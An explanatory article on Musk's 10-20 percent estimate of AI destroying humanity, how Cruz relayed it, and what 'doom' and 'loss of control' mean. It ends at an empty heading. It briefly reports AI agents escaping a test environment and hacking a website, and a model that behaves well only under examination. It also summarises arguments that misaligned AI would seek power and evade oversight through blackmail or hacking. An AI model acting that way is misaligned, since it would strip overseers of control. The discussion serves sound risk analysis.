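# Ted Cruz's report that Elon Musk put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 10 to 20 percent

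## What Cruz said on The View and where the figure came from

Ted Cruz, a Republican senator from Texas, said on the American television show *The View* on 9 September 2026 that Elon Musk had put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 10 to 20 percent. Cruz chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, which handles much of the Senate's AI legislation. Musk runs the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, and founded the AI company xAI in 2023. He gave the estimate in March 2025 as a guest on Cruz's podcast, *Verdict with Ted Cruz*.

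People who work on AI call a number like this a p(doom), slang for a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. An existential catastrophe is either human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects that leaves at least some people alive. Loss of control, a state in which humans can no longer direct or stop AI systems, would be a catastrophe of the second kind if nobody could ever reverse it, even if nobody died. A p(doom) therefore covers more than the chance that everyone dies, though in conversation, and often in the press, people use it as if it meant only that.

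### The broadcast

*The View* is a daytime talk show on ABC in which a panel of hosts interviews guests. Cruz had come to promote a new book. The moderator, Whoopi Goldberg, cut off booing before he reached the stage, and both the hosts and the audience groaned when he gave President Trump an A for the economy and prices, as Ortiz (2026) reported in *'The View' Hosts Groan at Ted Cruz Giving Trump an A*.

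According to Creepy Catalog's *Ted Cruz Went on 'The View' and Said Elon Musk Told Him*, co-host Alyssa Farah Griffin asked Cruz what Congress was going to do about a researcher's warning that AI could kill everyone within the decade. The researcher had given the warning when resigning from the AI company Anthropic the day before. Cruz called the comments "highly disturbing" and described the interview with Musk. He said he had asked Musk for the odds that AI destroys humanity, and Musk had answered 10 to 20 percent. Cruz said his reaction was "Holy crap", and he also mentioned how little time Musk thought the world might have.

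Most of that is paraphrase. TMZ's *Ted Cruz Says Elon Musk Told Him A.I. Has 10% to 20%* (2026) quotes only "Holy crap" and "highly disturbing" directly from Cruz. Both accounts give the same range, so the figure is more reliable than the wording around it. Neither account mentions Cruz naming a law or any other measure in reply, which is a little odd since the question was about what Congress would do.

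Musk gave the figure on the podcast, which was recorded for release, and journalists quoted it within days. TMZ nonetheless presented the remark as something Cruz had "revealed", and a viewer who had never heard of the podcast might well take "Elon Musk told me" to mean that Musk had told Cruz privately.

### Coxon's resignation and Hubinger's reply

The researcher was Jacob Coxon, aged 27, who had spent three years working on pretraining, first at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and then at Anthropic, which makes Claude. Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model, in which the model learns from an enormous body of text. On Tuesday 8 September, Coxon announced on X, the social network that Musk owns, that he had resigned and was leaving the industry. He wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and he accused both companies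 of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence".

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task. Self-improving AI systems do the research needed to build better ones. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) explains that this worries the people involved because a system that can improve itself gets better faster and becomes much harder to predict or control.

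Coxon's argument was narrower than the line about killing us all. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he thought the safety work at both companies could not withstand the pressure around it, though he did not call it fake. In his view, researchers inside the companies see the hazards clearly but carry on because they believe a competitor will move faster if they stop. He also thought private companies should not decide on their own whether to develop something of this kind.

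The widely quoted sentence is a claim about what other people believe. Coxon was reporting the fears of colleagues, including executives who, he said, choose sensible-sounding words for the press but admit in private that they are afraid. An outsider can learn something from this about the mood in the companies, but less about the size of the danger. Colleagues can confirm or deny such a claim, though, and two senior ones quickly confirmed it.

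Evan Hubinger leads alignment science at Anthropic. Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its makers or users intend. Hubinger replied on X that Coxon was correct: "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He estimated the chance at more than 10 percent within the next decade. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and was not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's work on scalable oversight (ways for people to supervise AI on tasks too hard for them to check directly), wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause extinction or something similarly bad, perhaps in the next few years. Marks also said that more senior employees are generally more concerned.

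Axios dates all three posts, including Hubinger's reply, to the night of 8 September, while Stanciuc dates the reply to the following day. Both could be right, since Stanciuc's article went online at 7:33 a.m. UTC on 9 September, which was 12:33 a.m. in California. Either way, the reply was public before Cruz appeared on *The View*.

Hubinger's estimate is similar to Musk's, so it is easy to see why Coxon's post reminded Cruz of the podcast. But Hubinger's "more than 10 percent" has no upper limit, unlike Musk's 10 to 20 percent, so it could mean 11 percent or 60 percent.

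Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, objected that Coxon's post was vague because it named no project that somebody could shut down, included no emails or examples of executives ignoring a warning sign, and proposed no legislation. The technology journalist Taylor Lorenz, whom Forlini quotes, accused Coxon of "vagueposting and fomenting fear" and expected bad policy to follow. Ian Krietzberg of Puck News said Coxon was not a whistleblower in the ordinary sense, because he had disclosed nothing about either company that was not already public. These are fair complaints about the post as evidence, since it did not explain how AI would kill everyone.

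Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that many people saw Hubinger's reply, which came weeks before a stock market flotation that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion, as either a terrible communications blunder or calculated fear marketing. On the marketing theory, a company that calls its product dangerous also implies that it is powerful, and may be inviting regulation that would suit the largest firms. The theory does not fit Coxon very well, because he gave up his Anthropic shares when he left, as Forlini notes, and so stood to lose money while his former colleagues stood to make a great deal. It is harder to rule out for people who stayed, although "we do not have a plan" would be an odd marketing message.

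The post had more than 150 million views within two days, and the singer Sheryl Crow urged her Instagram followers to take Coxon seriously. Forlini suggests that the public was more willing to listen than before, partly because OpenAI's AI agents had recently escaped from a restricted test environment and hacked the website of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Courtney Rozen reported for Reuters on 10 September that the reaction in Congress was broader than after earlier warnings from company staff, and included lawmakers who do not often join debates about AI. With the post getting this much attention, a senator on a book tour could expect to be asked about it.

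### The interview of March 2025

Cruz and a co-host, Ben Ferguson, recorded the interview at the White House about fifty days into the Trump administration. Musk was then leading the Department of Government Efficiency, or DOGE, the administration's project to cut federal spending. The interview premiered on 17 March 2025, according to the Singju Post (2025), a website that publishes transcripts. The podcast, Verdict with Ted Cruz, split the conversation into parts, and the full title of *Part 2* includes "Killer Robots". That episode's description includes Musk's prediction that humans will set foot on Mars by 2029 but not his estimate about the end of humanity.

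AI came up late, after long discussions of unused software licences, fraud, and attacks on Tesla charging stations. The first question was how AI would change life for a normal person in ten years. Musk said that by then AI would probably do almost anything cognitive better than a human could, and would be smarter than the smartest human. He also predicted billions of humanoid robots, and said cars would drive themselves for about half of all miles within five years and about 90 percent within ten. Asked about people's jobs, Musk said that robots would supply goods and services for next to nothing, and that the hard part would be finding fulfilment and meaning.

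The figure came from Musk's answer when Cruz then asked whether Skynet was real and how real the prospect was of "killer robots annihilating humanity". Skynet is the military computer system in the *Terminator* films that turns on its makers and tries to exterminate the human race.

Musk replied "20 percent likely, maybe 10 percent", as worded in The Spectator's *Elon Musk's AI predictions should terrify us*, a column from the same week. Asked for a time frame, he said five to ten years. The questioner seems to have been surprised ("So soon?"), and Musk confirmed that he could see a world where it was possible. He then said, more cheerfully, that the glass was "80 to 90% full", meaning that he thought "extreme prosperity for all" was 80 percent likely.

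The exchange takes up a few lines in the middle of a conversation mostly about government waste. Musk did not say how he had arrived at the figure, and nobody asked. The idea of annihilation by killer robots came from the question, and Musk gave a probability for it without changing the terms. His probabilities for the destruction of humanity and for extreme prosperity for everyone add up to about 100 percent, which leaves almost no room for an outcome in between.

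Musk's other uses of 80 to 20 are another reason not to read much precision into the figure. He made the same split twice more in the interview, according to The Singju Post's transcript. He said he thought the money DOGE was tracking down was 80 percent waste and 20 percent fraud, and he later attributed the state of the government's books to 80 percent incompetence and 20 percent malice. It seems more likely that he uses 80 to 20 to mean "mostly one thing, but with a serious amount of the other" than that he worked out each split separately. The estimate could still be sincere, and he has given similar odds on other occasions, but it probably doesn't rest on a calculation that separates 20 percent from, say, 15 or 25.

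### Mistakes in the later reports

TMZ said the podcast was from "back in January". Creepy Catalog gives the correct date, March 2025. The mistake probably arose because the podcast rebroadcast the interview at New Year 2026. The date matters mainly because Musk attached a period of five to ten years to his estimate. That period ends between March 2030 and March 2035, and counting from January 2026 puts the end ten months too late. The wrong date also makes the estimate look like Musk's recent opinion, formed after another year of progress in AI.

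The Singju Post's transcript leaves out the "20 percent" in Musk's answer. It reads "Likely, maybe 10%", and gives the time frame as "Actually 10 years". Someone who relied on that page alone would conclude that Cruz had doubled the top of the range on *The View*. But the answer makes little sense without the missing figure, because people don't usually call a one-in-ten chance likely. A few lines later, the same transcript has the glass 80 to 90 percent full, which leaves it 10 to 20 percent empty, the same range Cruz reported.

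The number of years is harder to determine from the text, because "So soon?" would be a natural response to either five or ten years. The Spectator is better evidence, since it printed "in five to ten years" in the week of the interview. TMZ and Creepy Catalog give the same period. "Actually 10 years" looks like a mishearing of "five to 10 years" by a person or program that had also just missed the "20 percent".

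Some headlines dropped the lower end of the range. TMZ's subheading had Musk giving AI a "20% Chance of Killing Us All", and Creepy Catalog's headline also used only the higher figure. If anything, Musk seemed to favour the lower figure, since he said 20 first and then corrected himself with "maybe 10".

Creepy Catalog reports that Cruz said "Holy crap" in response to Musk's estimate during the interview, and said it again on *The View*. In the interview transcript, the words appear at the very start, just after Musk is welcomed to the programme, and refer to the impact of his first fifty days in Washington. After the estimate, the transcript has only "So soon?" and a follow-up question. But the transcript also leaves out "20 percent", so it may have left out an exclamation too. Most likely, Cruz was describing how he had felt when he told the story a year and a half later, and Creepy Catalog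 took this for a quotation.

Creepy Catalog makes a more consequential mix-up with a remark that came moments later. It reports Musk adding that if there were going to be killer robots, he would rather they were American than Chinese. In The Singju Post's transcript, the interviewer says "I'd rather they be American killer robots than Chinese" while asking Musk about the race with China. The transcript labels both Cruz and Ferguson "interviewer", so the label alone doesn't show which of them was speaking. But the speaker calls this "my view", and Cruz has pressed the same view as a committee chairman. The Senate Commerce Committee's *We Must Do Both*, a press release about his appearances at two AI summits, quotes him saying that AI is coming "whether you like it or not" and that the question is which nation wins the race.

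The line was Cruz's, and Musk neither endorsed nor objected to it. He answered the question that came with it, whether America would win. He thought it probably would, and that after that the result would depend on who controlled the factories that make AI chips.

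## Musk's estimates from 2014 to 2026

Musk had been warning about AI for almost ten years before he started putting the risk at 10 to 20 percent. Two of his warnings from 2014 included no estimate of the probability. In August he wrote on Twitter that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons, and in October he told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that the people developing it were "summoning the demon". TechRadar made that line its quote of the day nearly twelve years later, in *'With artificial intelligence, we are summoning the demon'* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026).

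In November 2017, Rolling Stone reported that Musk put the chance of making AI safe at 5 to 10 percent, a much gloomier estimate than any he has given since. Taken literally, it implies a 90 to 95 percent chance of failure. That is not necessarily the chance of human extinction, because an unsafe AI could do a great deal of harm and still leave people alive. But the estimate is hard to reconcile with a 10 or 20 percent chance of the end of humanity unless people would be very lucky after a failure or Musk has changed his mind.

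Musk sounded calmer by 2023. *Elon Musk tells senators AI is a double-edged sword* (Edgerton, 2023) reported that he told a bipartisan Senate forum that September that AI could be a tremendous source of good but could also destroy civilization. Around the same time, he told reporters that the chance of AI killing everyone was low but above zero.

### How the number arrived

Musk first gave the 10 to 20 percent range in March 2024 at the Abundance Summit, a four-day technology conference, and took it from Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist whose work on neural networks underlies modern AI. He said there was some chance that AI would end humanity and that he "probably" agreed with Hinton that it was about 10 or 20 percent "or something like that". Kashmir Reader's *Elon Musk says there could be around 20 pc chances of AI*, which relays a Business Insider report, adds that Musk thought the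 benefits worth the risk and did not explain how he had calculated the figure.

In October 2024, Musk repeated the range at an investment summit in Riyadh, while he was raising billions of dollars for xAI. In Fortune, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024) quotes him as saying that AI would most likely be great, with a chance that "could be 10% to 20%, that it goes bad". "Goes bad" is looser than "end humanity" and could cover anything from mass unemployment to extinction. Proto Thema (2024), a Greek news site, nonetheless reported the speech as a warning that AI might wipe humanity out.

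At the end of February 2025, Musk told the podcaster Joe Rogan that there was only a 20 percent chance of annihilation. The exchange on *Verdict* followed within three weeks. Later in 2025, at an event called X Takeover, he said the future was 80 or maybe 90 percent likely to be "awesome" and put the chance of a "maybe not awesome situation like Terminator" at about 10 percent, according to PolitiQuote's *I think it's 80%, maybe 90% likely to be awesome*.

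| Date | Occasion | Number | Outcome Musk named | Years given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August and October 2014 | Twitter post; talk at MIT | None | Worse than nuclear weapons; "summoning the demon" | None |
| November 2017 | Rolling Stone profile | 5 to 10% chance of success | Making AI safe | None |
| September 2023 | Senate AI forum | "Above zero", but low | AI kills everyone | None |
| March 2024 | Abundance Summit | About 10 or 20% | AI ends humanity | None |
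| October 2024 | Investment summit, Riyadh | 10 to 20% | AI "goes bad" | None |
| February 2025 | Joe Rogan's podcast | 20% | Annihilation | None |
| March 2025 | *Verdict with Ted Cruz* | 20%, "maybe 10%" | Killer robots annihilate humanity (Cruz's wording) | 5 to 10 |
| 2025 | X Takeover | About 10% | A situation "like Terminator" | None |
| April 2026 | Testimony against OpenAI | None | AI "could kill us all" | None |
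| July 2026 | Interview with The Economist | "Not zero" | Risk from AI and robots | None |
| September 2026 | Interview with Chinese state television | 10% | People being "replaced" | None, though the question looked ten years ahead |

The outcome Musk described varies much more from row to row than the odds he gave. Between March 2024 and the end of 2025, he gave roughly the same odds for the end of humanity, AI going bad and a scenario like a science fiction film. He specified a time frame only once, on *Verdict*.

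AI changed a lot over those months. At the launch of xAI's Grok 4 model in July 2025, Jimmy Ba of xAI said that Grok 2 had been only a concept a year before (Fortune, 2025). An estimate can reasonably stay the same through rapid progress if the person giving it expected that progress. Musk told The Economist in 2026 that AI was developing pretty much as he had thought it would.

But factors other than speed could also have changed Musk's estimate. Over the same period, he came to think that nobody could stop AI, that China had a good chance of leading the field at some point, and that his own company had fallen behind. Some of this should have shifted a careful estimate up or down. He borrowed the range and has published no derivation of it, so the most likely explanation for its steadiness is that he remembers it and repeats it. He has expressed the fear itself for twelve years, to very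 different audiences.

Musk sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2024, accusing them of abandoning the company's original purpose as a nonprofit. On 28 April 2026 he testified in a federal court in Oakland, where he told the nine jurors that AI "could kill us all" (Roytburg, 2026). He said he wanted a future like *Star Trek* rather than a "Terminator outcome", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Musk warns against 'Terminator outcome' in OpenAI testimony*. The danger of AI was part of his case because he argued that OpenAI had betrayed a mission to protect people from it.

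### The Economist interview

Zanny Minton Beddoes, editor-in-chief of The Economist, interviewed Musk at Tesla's factory in Texas in July 2026. She had listened to his old podcasts and asked him about the number in a way that Cruz and Ferguson had not.

In The Economist's *The full-length interview with Elon Musk* (2026), Musk predicted that AI would exceed the sum of human intelligence in about five years. He also predicted that by 2036, barring something like a third world war, there would be such abundance that money would no longer matter. The interviewer, Minton Beddoes, asked whether he was sure that humans would no longer be in control by then. Musk thought it unlikely that humans would still be in control, and compared them to chimpanzees, which nobody would expect to be in charge of humans.

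That is a forecast of loss of control, which Musk considers probable but evidently doesn't count as the bad outcome. He said people should try to make sure AI has good values and cares about humanity, and that he thought it probably would. Ten years earlier, he had said that rapid self-improvement by AI terrified him most, and that people would at best be its pet Labradors. Minton Beddoes reminded him of this, and he replied that Labradors are pretty happy creatures.

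Minton Beddoes then quoted the 10 to 20 percent figure from Cruz's podcast, said Musk now seemed very relaxed, and asked if he had changed his view. Musk said the risk was still "not zero", but that he had reached the philosophical conclusion "to look on the bright side". He said he could see no way to stop the momentum of AI and robots. At times he even thought that if there were a stop button, people probably shouldn't press it, because the most likely outcome was abundance for everyone. When she suggested that he had decided to hope for the best and go along for the ride, he agreed.

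She later asked him whether he still thought there was a 10 to 20 percent chance that killer robots would end humanity. Musk said that in the long run we are all dead. He said that, according to standard physics, the universe will cool into a thin grey soup, and that with a destination like that, it is all about the journey. She pointed out that ten years is not very far away and asked about boarding a rocket with the same odds. Musk said all anyone can do is try to minimize the probability of the bad outcome.

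Musk had two clear chances to repeat or withdraw the number and did neither. "Not zero" is consistent with both 1 percent and 50 percent. The heat death of the universe is a strange reply to a question about the next decade, and it reads as if he would rather not discuss the figure. He later insisted that he was no Candide, the hero of Voltaire's novel who learns to believe that all is for the best, and said he could go from exhilaration to terror about AI on any given day. The numbers he gives in public have hardly differed, which is odd if his feelings really change that much in a day.

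Musk's resignation to the risk also predated 2026. At the Grok 4 launch in 2025, he said that AI would most likely be good for humanity, and that even if it wasn't, he would like to be alive to see it happen.

Several outlets added a number that Musk had not given. Fong wrote in *Musk highlights existential threat amid headlong race for AI*, for Hong Kong's The Standard, that Musk had "offered a stark assessment" of a 10 to 20 percent chance of annihilation. The title of DoNews' *AI有20%的概率消灭人类！* (2026) means "AI has a 20 percent chance of wiping out humanity!", but the article reports only that the host asked about 10 to 20 percent and that Musk did not deny the danger. The transcript site CEOInterviews.AI made the same error in its summary of The Economist's *Elon Musk on AI* (2026), a ten-minute clip from the interview. According to the summary, Musk maintains the 10 to 20 percent estimate,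 but in the transcript below it, Minton Beddoes gives the figure both times.

The Economist's own write-up, *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity*, does not mention the range. It quotes "look on the bright side" and comments that this choice "conveniently serves his own interests".

### September 2026

Musk endorsed slowing AI down seven weeks after saying that nobody could stop it. On 12 September, four days after Coxon's resignation and three after Cruz's appearance on *The View*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a statement arguing that companies must improve their models more slowly. He listed risks including loss of control, cyberattacks and bioterrorism. Musk shared the post exactly an hour later and added "Dario is right", according to *Elon Musk and Sam Altman Agree With Anthropic Boss* (James, 2026). Altman also agreed, and promised independent evaluators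 the kind of access that OpenAI's employees have.

Musk's three words contain no such commitment. They fit poorly with the idea that people should enjoy the ride, but they don't flatly contradict what he had said in July, because slowing is different from stopping.

Musk gave another estimate on 23 September, in an interview with Chinese state television. The interviewer asked what life would be like with a billion humanoid robots, which Musk expects within ten years. According to the Chinese transcript from the broadcaster's business channel, 央视财经 (2026), Musk said he would concentrate on the optimistic outlook, which he put at 90 percent. He added that nobody should ignore the 10 percent risk of being replaced, so people must take AI safety very seriously. He then described a future in which everyone has a robot companion like C-3PO or R2-D2 from *Star Wars*. Life.ru's *Личный R2-D2 вместо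 восстания машин* (2026), a Russian report on the interview, gives the same figures, with 90 percent for a favourable scenario and 10 percent for a negative one.

This figure is weak evidence that Musk had become less worried, although it is half the top of his range. He had already said about 10 percent at X Takeover, and "replaced" might refer to the human species or to human workers (the Chinese word, 替代, works for both). He also had reasons to sound optimistic, since he was speaking to an audience in China, where Tesla has a major factory, in an interview that began with praise for Xi Jinping and moved on to robots that Tesla hopes to sell. Still, he gave the odds of disaster without being asked for them.

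### What Musk has done about the risk

Musk helped found OpenAI in 2015. He said in court that the decision came from a conversation with Google's co-founder Larry Page, who had called him a "speciesist" for siding with humans over machines. He gave The Economist a more strategic reason, saying that Google had more or less a monopoly on AI and OpenAI was a counterweight.

In March 2023 Musk signed an open letter that called on AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. He had incorporated xAI in Nevada about two weeks before the letter came out, and he announced the company that July. When Minton Beddoes raised the letter, he said he was just one of many signers. xAI, now called SpaceXAI, is part of SpaceX, and she noted that SpaceX, judging by its prospectus, appeared to expect the overwhelming share of its revenue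 to come from AI.

Musk said that he had long declined to take part in AI. After he created OpenAI, Anthropic's founders left it to start their own company, which now leads the field. He said his actions had therefore "really accelerated AI", which he had not intended. Since every option seemed to speed up AI, he could either be sad about it or "join the club".

A person can believe AI has a 20 percent chance of destroying humanity and still build it, provided that it is coming anyway and that one more company makes little difference to the danger. Musk can't easily argue the second point, because by his account one of his earlier companies accidentally led to two of the most important AI developers in the world.

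His conduct is weaker evidence about whether he believes the number. He called AI a demon in 2014, nine years before he had xAI's models to sell, and was still saying much the same thing when he lost his lawsuit against OpenAI in May 2026. This counts against the view that he doesn't mean it or says it to make his product sound powerful. His emphasis has changed with his business interests, though, and the danger that used to be his main message is now something he mentions in passing when he talks about robots.

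### Truth-seeking AI and review by competitors

Musk thinks that, to be safe, an AI should be "maximally truth-seeking" and curious. He told The Economist that he considers this the most important thing for AI safety, and that such an AI would foster humanity.

Musk did not explain why seeking truth would make an AI kind. It could know exactly what people want and have no inclination to provide it. Curiosity doesn't guarantee kindness either, since scientists are curious about the mice they experiment on. Honesty would help with some problems, because an AI that reports honestly on its own reasoning is easier to supervise, but being honest with people isn't the same as wanting to find things out. Musk's company xAI had been trying to build a truth-seeking AI, yet its chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler" shortly before the Grok 4 launch. Grok is not a superintelligence, but its failure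 is not an encouraging sign for Musk's approach.

His second proposal is more practical. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, called for the American government to set up a body through which the industry would test its own models. Musk, who had talked to Hassabis for several hours before that proposal appeared, wanted something quicker. He suggested that the leading companies, including Chinese ones, hold a call every few weeks to discuss safety and security (Fortune, 2026). Before releasing a new frontier model, a company would let its competitors test it for a week or two, without handing over the model. If they found something dangerous and the developer did nothing about it, they would alert the American or Chinese government, which could restrict the release.

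Musk doubts that officials who don't work at the frontier can tell which models are dangerous. He thinks rivals can, and that they will readily point out each other's faults. He compared the arrangement to the film industry's age ratings. As a recent example, he said that Amazon, rather than anyone in government, spotted the cybersecurity risks of Anthropic's Mythos model and called the White House, which then stepped in.

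This could work reasonably well for dangers that show up in a week of testing, such as skill at breaking into computers. It would work less well for a model that behaves well only while people are examining it. Rivals also have a reason to exaggerate, because delaying a competitor is profitable, and a reason to go easy on each other if each will be tested in turn.

The bigger gap is that the review happens just before release. Musk said in the same interview that Anthropic had Mythos ready in February and certainly had something much better by July, which it had not released. If he is right, companies have their most capable models for months before reviewers can examine them. Those months matter a great deal to someone who worries about loss of control, and not only about what customers might do with a model.

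Musk called for the scheme to start immediately, and said six months was a long time at the current pace. By then he had suggested it to Hassabis but apparently not yet to Amodei. In the September interview he proposed that China and the United States set up a working group on AI safety regulation, because neither could do the job alone. CGTN's *Elon Musk calls for lower tariffs and joint AI safety rules* (2026) reports that he called such cooperation crucial for global safety.

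His third idea for the Chinese audience was to speed up human communication. He said a person can put out perhaps 100 bits per second at best, while computers exchange trillions. Neuralink, his brain-implant company, is trying to raise that limit, and Musk thinks faster communication would better align people and machines. It might help people tell an AI what they want, but it wouldn't make the AI's goals match theirs.

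### Musk's record as a forecaster

Musk often puts dates on his predictions, and many of those dates have passed. His record on self-driving is bad. In October 2016 he said that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, which did not happen. In April 2019 he predicted that more than a million Tesla robotaxis would be on the road the following year. Tesla opened its first robotaxi service in June 2025, in Austin, with a handful of cars and an employee in each. On *Verdict* he forecast that cars will drive themselves for half of all miles by 2030.

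Musk's dates for Mars have also slipped. In 2017 he presented a plan to land cargo ships there in 2022 and send people in 2024. No SpaceX ship has landed on Mars. By the time of the Cruz interview, less than eight years after he presented the plan, the date for the first humans had slipped five years, to 2029. In September 2026 he said he still hoped to achieve a rapidly reusable rocket soon. He thinks a settlement would cost too much without one.

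His predictions about AI have been more accurate, though they still tend to be early. In March 2024 he wrote that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025, and smarter than all humans combined by 2029. The first prediction is hard to score because "smarter" could mean many things. But in July 2026 he put AI ahead of at least 90 percent of professional software engineers, and software is one of the things AI does best. If AI had not passed all of them by then, it was not smarter than every human in 2025. He has since moved the second date to about 2031.

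In Riyadh, Musk said that AI would be able to do anything a human can do, "possibly within the next one to two years". The two years ended in October 2026. Three months earlier, he had agreed with Minton Beddoes that humanoid robots could not yet do physical jobs such as assembly, so the forecast failed as stated. It came far closer for work done at a computer than most people would have guessed in 2024. Proto Thema also reported that he predicted around 10,000 humanoid robots by 2040. That must be an error for 10 billion, the number he now expects in about fifteen years.

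*Elon Musk admits rival Anthropic is AI front-runner* (Zimmermann, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Musk conceded that he "was clearly wrong" about Anthropic and that no company had released a model as good as Anthropic's best. The Economist disagrees with Musk about a great deal but considers his predictions worth taking seriously because he does so much to shape the future himself. Minton Beddoes told him that people could quibble about how quickly Starship would reach its targets, but that, given his record, it should reach them eventually.

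This record is only partly relevant to the 10 to 20 percent estimate. The missed deadlines are mostly promises about Musk's own products, where optimism helps sell cars and shares, whereas the estimate is a probability. Testing whether things he calls 20 percent likely happen about a fifth of the time would require a long list of his forecasts with probabilities, but he mostly predicts dates.

Musk's record does give a reason to distrust his "five to ten years", because he usually predicts that technology will arrive sooner than it does. If he is early about superintelligence, he is probably early about its danger too, which would delay the risk without reducing it. This habit is a stronger reason to doubt the other side of his forecast, a billion robots and the end of money by 2036, which closely resembles his missed prediction of a million robotaxis in 2020.

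## Which outcome, which years and what kind of probability

On the podcast, Cruz asked about robots annihilating humanity, which fairly clearly means that everyone dies. TMZ's headline about *The View* used a looser phrase, "destroying humanity", which could mean the death of every human being, the collapse of civilization with some survivors, or a future in which people survive but have permanently lost control. People use "doom" for all three, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*, published the week Coxon resigned. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives much the same list and adds that there is no standard method for calculating p(doom).

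### Extinction, collapse and loss of control

Extinction is the simplest case because nobody recovers from it. How bad a collapse is depends on what the survivors do next. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) follows the philosopher Toby Ord and counts an event as an existential catastrophe if it drastically reduces the value of the futures that civilization could realistically have. By that standard, a takeover in which nobody died could qualify, while a war that killed most people would not if the survivors' descendants rebuilt everything within a few centuries.

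People disagree most about what "loss of control" means. In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) looked for an agreed definition in writing about AI, and then in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, but found none. The definition in *International AI Safety Report 2026* requires that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible. A bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal has a much broader definition, which includes an AI system that deviates from rules its designers or operators have set. If the bill is read literally, loss of control had already happened when OpenAI's agents escaped from their test environment, so its probability would be 100 percent.

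Stix and colleagues sort cases of loss of control by how much harm they do and how hard they are to contain. "Deviation" is harmful but fairly easy to contain, "bounded" loss of control is very damaging but still possible to contain, and "strict" loss of control is as severe and permanent as an event can be, such as human extinction. They left out human disempowerment as too uncertain, so the scale doesn't cover a future in which people live comfortably under machines they can't overrule.

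Losing control of an AI system might not be catastrophic. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the previous edition, compares it with computer viruses, which have long spread almost irreversibly without bringing down the internet. The comparison is only somewhat reassuring, because computer viruses don't make plans as an AI system might.

### Weapons, misaligned AI and delegation

The phrase "killer robots" also leaves open who is responsible for the killing. Axios describes two broad routes to catastrophe, in which people either use extremely powerful AI as a weapon or lose control of it. In the first, the AI does what someone tells it to do. A government could send out armed robots, or a terrorist could use a model to help with a biological weapon.

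A misaligned AI could cause harm without anyone ordering it to. Carlsmith contrasts this with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread. An AI system with its own goals would have a reason to gain power, because power helps with almost any goal, and to stop people from interfering. It wouldn't need to hate anyone or have robots, since it could pay, persuade or blackmail people, or hack the systems they depend on. Carlsmith thinks it could get much of its power peacefully, by selling useful goods and services.

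People could also lose control without any AI resisting them. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) distinguishes active loss of control, in which AI circumvents or opposes human oversight, from passive loss of control, in which people hand important decisions to AI because they trust it or because their competitors are doing the same. The passive kind can happen without a dramatic event, so "killer robots" describes it poorly.

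Different causes need different remedies. Musk's truth-seeking AI is meant to prevent misalignment, and would do little to stop a general from ordering an attack. *I'd Rather We Not Build Killer Robots At All* (Nellis, 2026) reports that Cruz repeated his preference for American killer robots over Chinese ones to Politico in September 2026. That preference makes sense mainly for weapons, which their owners control, because a misaligned system would not take America's side just because Americans had built it.

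Musk has never said how he divides his 10 to 20 percent between these causes. Skynet, the example in Cruz's question, involves both, since it is a military system that turns on its makers. But Musk mostly talks about the values AI will have, so he probably means misaligned AI.

### Musk's two answers

Musk is hard to classify by p(doom) because he expects abundance but doubts that humans will still be in control in ten years, as he told The Economist. In February 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that if there were a million times more silicon intelligence than biological intelligence, it would be "foolish to assume" that people could keep control of it. When Patel suggested that this made him a doomer in some sense, Musk said he was just trying to be realistic.

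If humans are unlikely to be in control, the chance that they lose control is more than 50 percent. Musk's p(doom) is therefore 10 to 20 percent if doom means annihilation, and more than 50 percent if it means loss of control. The larger figure includes the smaller one, because annihilation would also end human control. Subtracting the chance of annihilation, which is at most 20 percent, leaves more than 30 percent for futures in which people are alive but not in control.

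Musk has a fairly definite picture of life in those futures. He has recommended the *Culture* novels by Iain M. Banks, in which vastly intelligent machines called Minds run a civilization where nobody lacks anything. He told Patel the novels were probably the closest thing to a non-dystopian outcome. Minton Beddoes, who had started reading them because of him, didn't find that future very appealing because she thought the humans in it had no agency. Musk replied that they did, "in their small way".

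Patel had raised a similar worry, pointing out that humans are trying to understand the universe, as Musk wants AI to do, but aren't helping chimpanzees expand. Musk answered that people had made protected zones for chimpanzees. Asked whether that was the best humans could hope for, he said an AI with the right values would care about expanding human civilization.

Whether a comfortable life under the Minds counts as doom depends partly on values. Carlsmith gives a 95 percent chance that permanent, unintentional disempowerment of humanity would be an existential catastrophe. Disempowerment might not be catastrophic if the AI systems that took over created a good future, perhaps because all very intelligent systems end up with similar goals. He doubts that they do, since a program built to lose at chess doesn't start playing to win as it gets smarter.

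Carlsmith doesn't think humans must keep power forever. Sharing it with AI may turn out to be right, but he wants people to choose that knowingly instead of having AI force it on them. By Musk's own account, people wouldn't get to choose the future he describes, since he doesn't think anyone could stop it.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) makes the more comforting point that control has levels, and that people can lose a lower, less crucial level without losing a higher one. A company can let AI plan its delivery routes and still decide what business it is in. In the *Culture* novels, however, people keep control of lower-level choices, such as how to spend their afternoons, while the Minds make most other decisions. Anyone who considers a permanent loss of control at the top level a catastrophe should put Musk's p(doom) above 50 percent, even though Musk expects to enjoy that future.

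### Five to ten years

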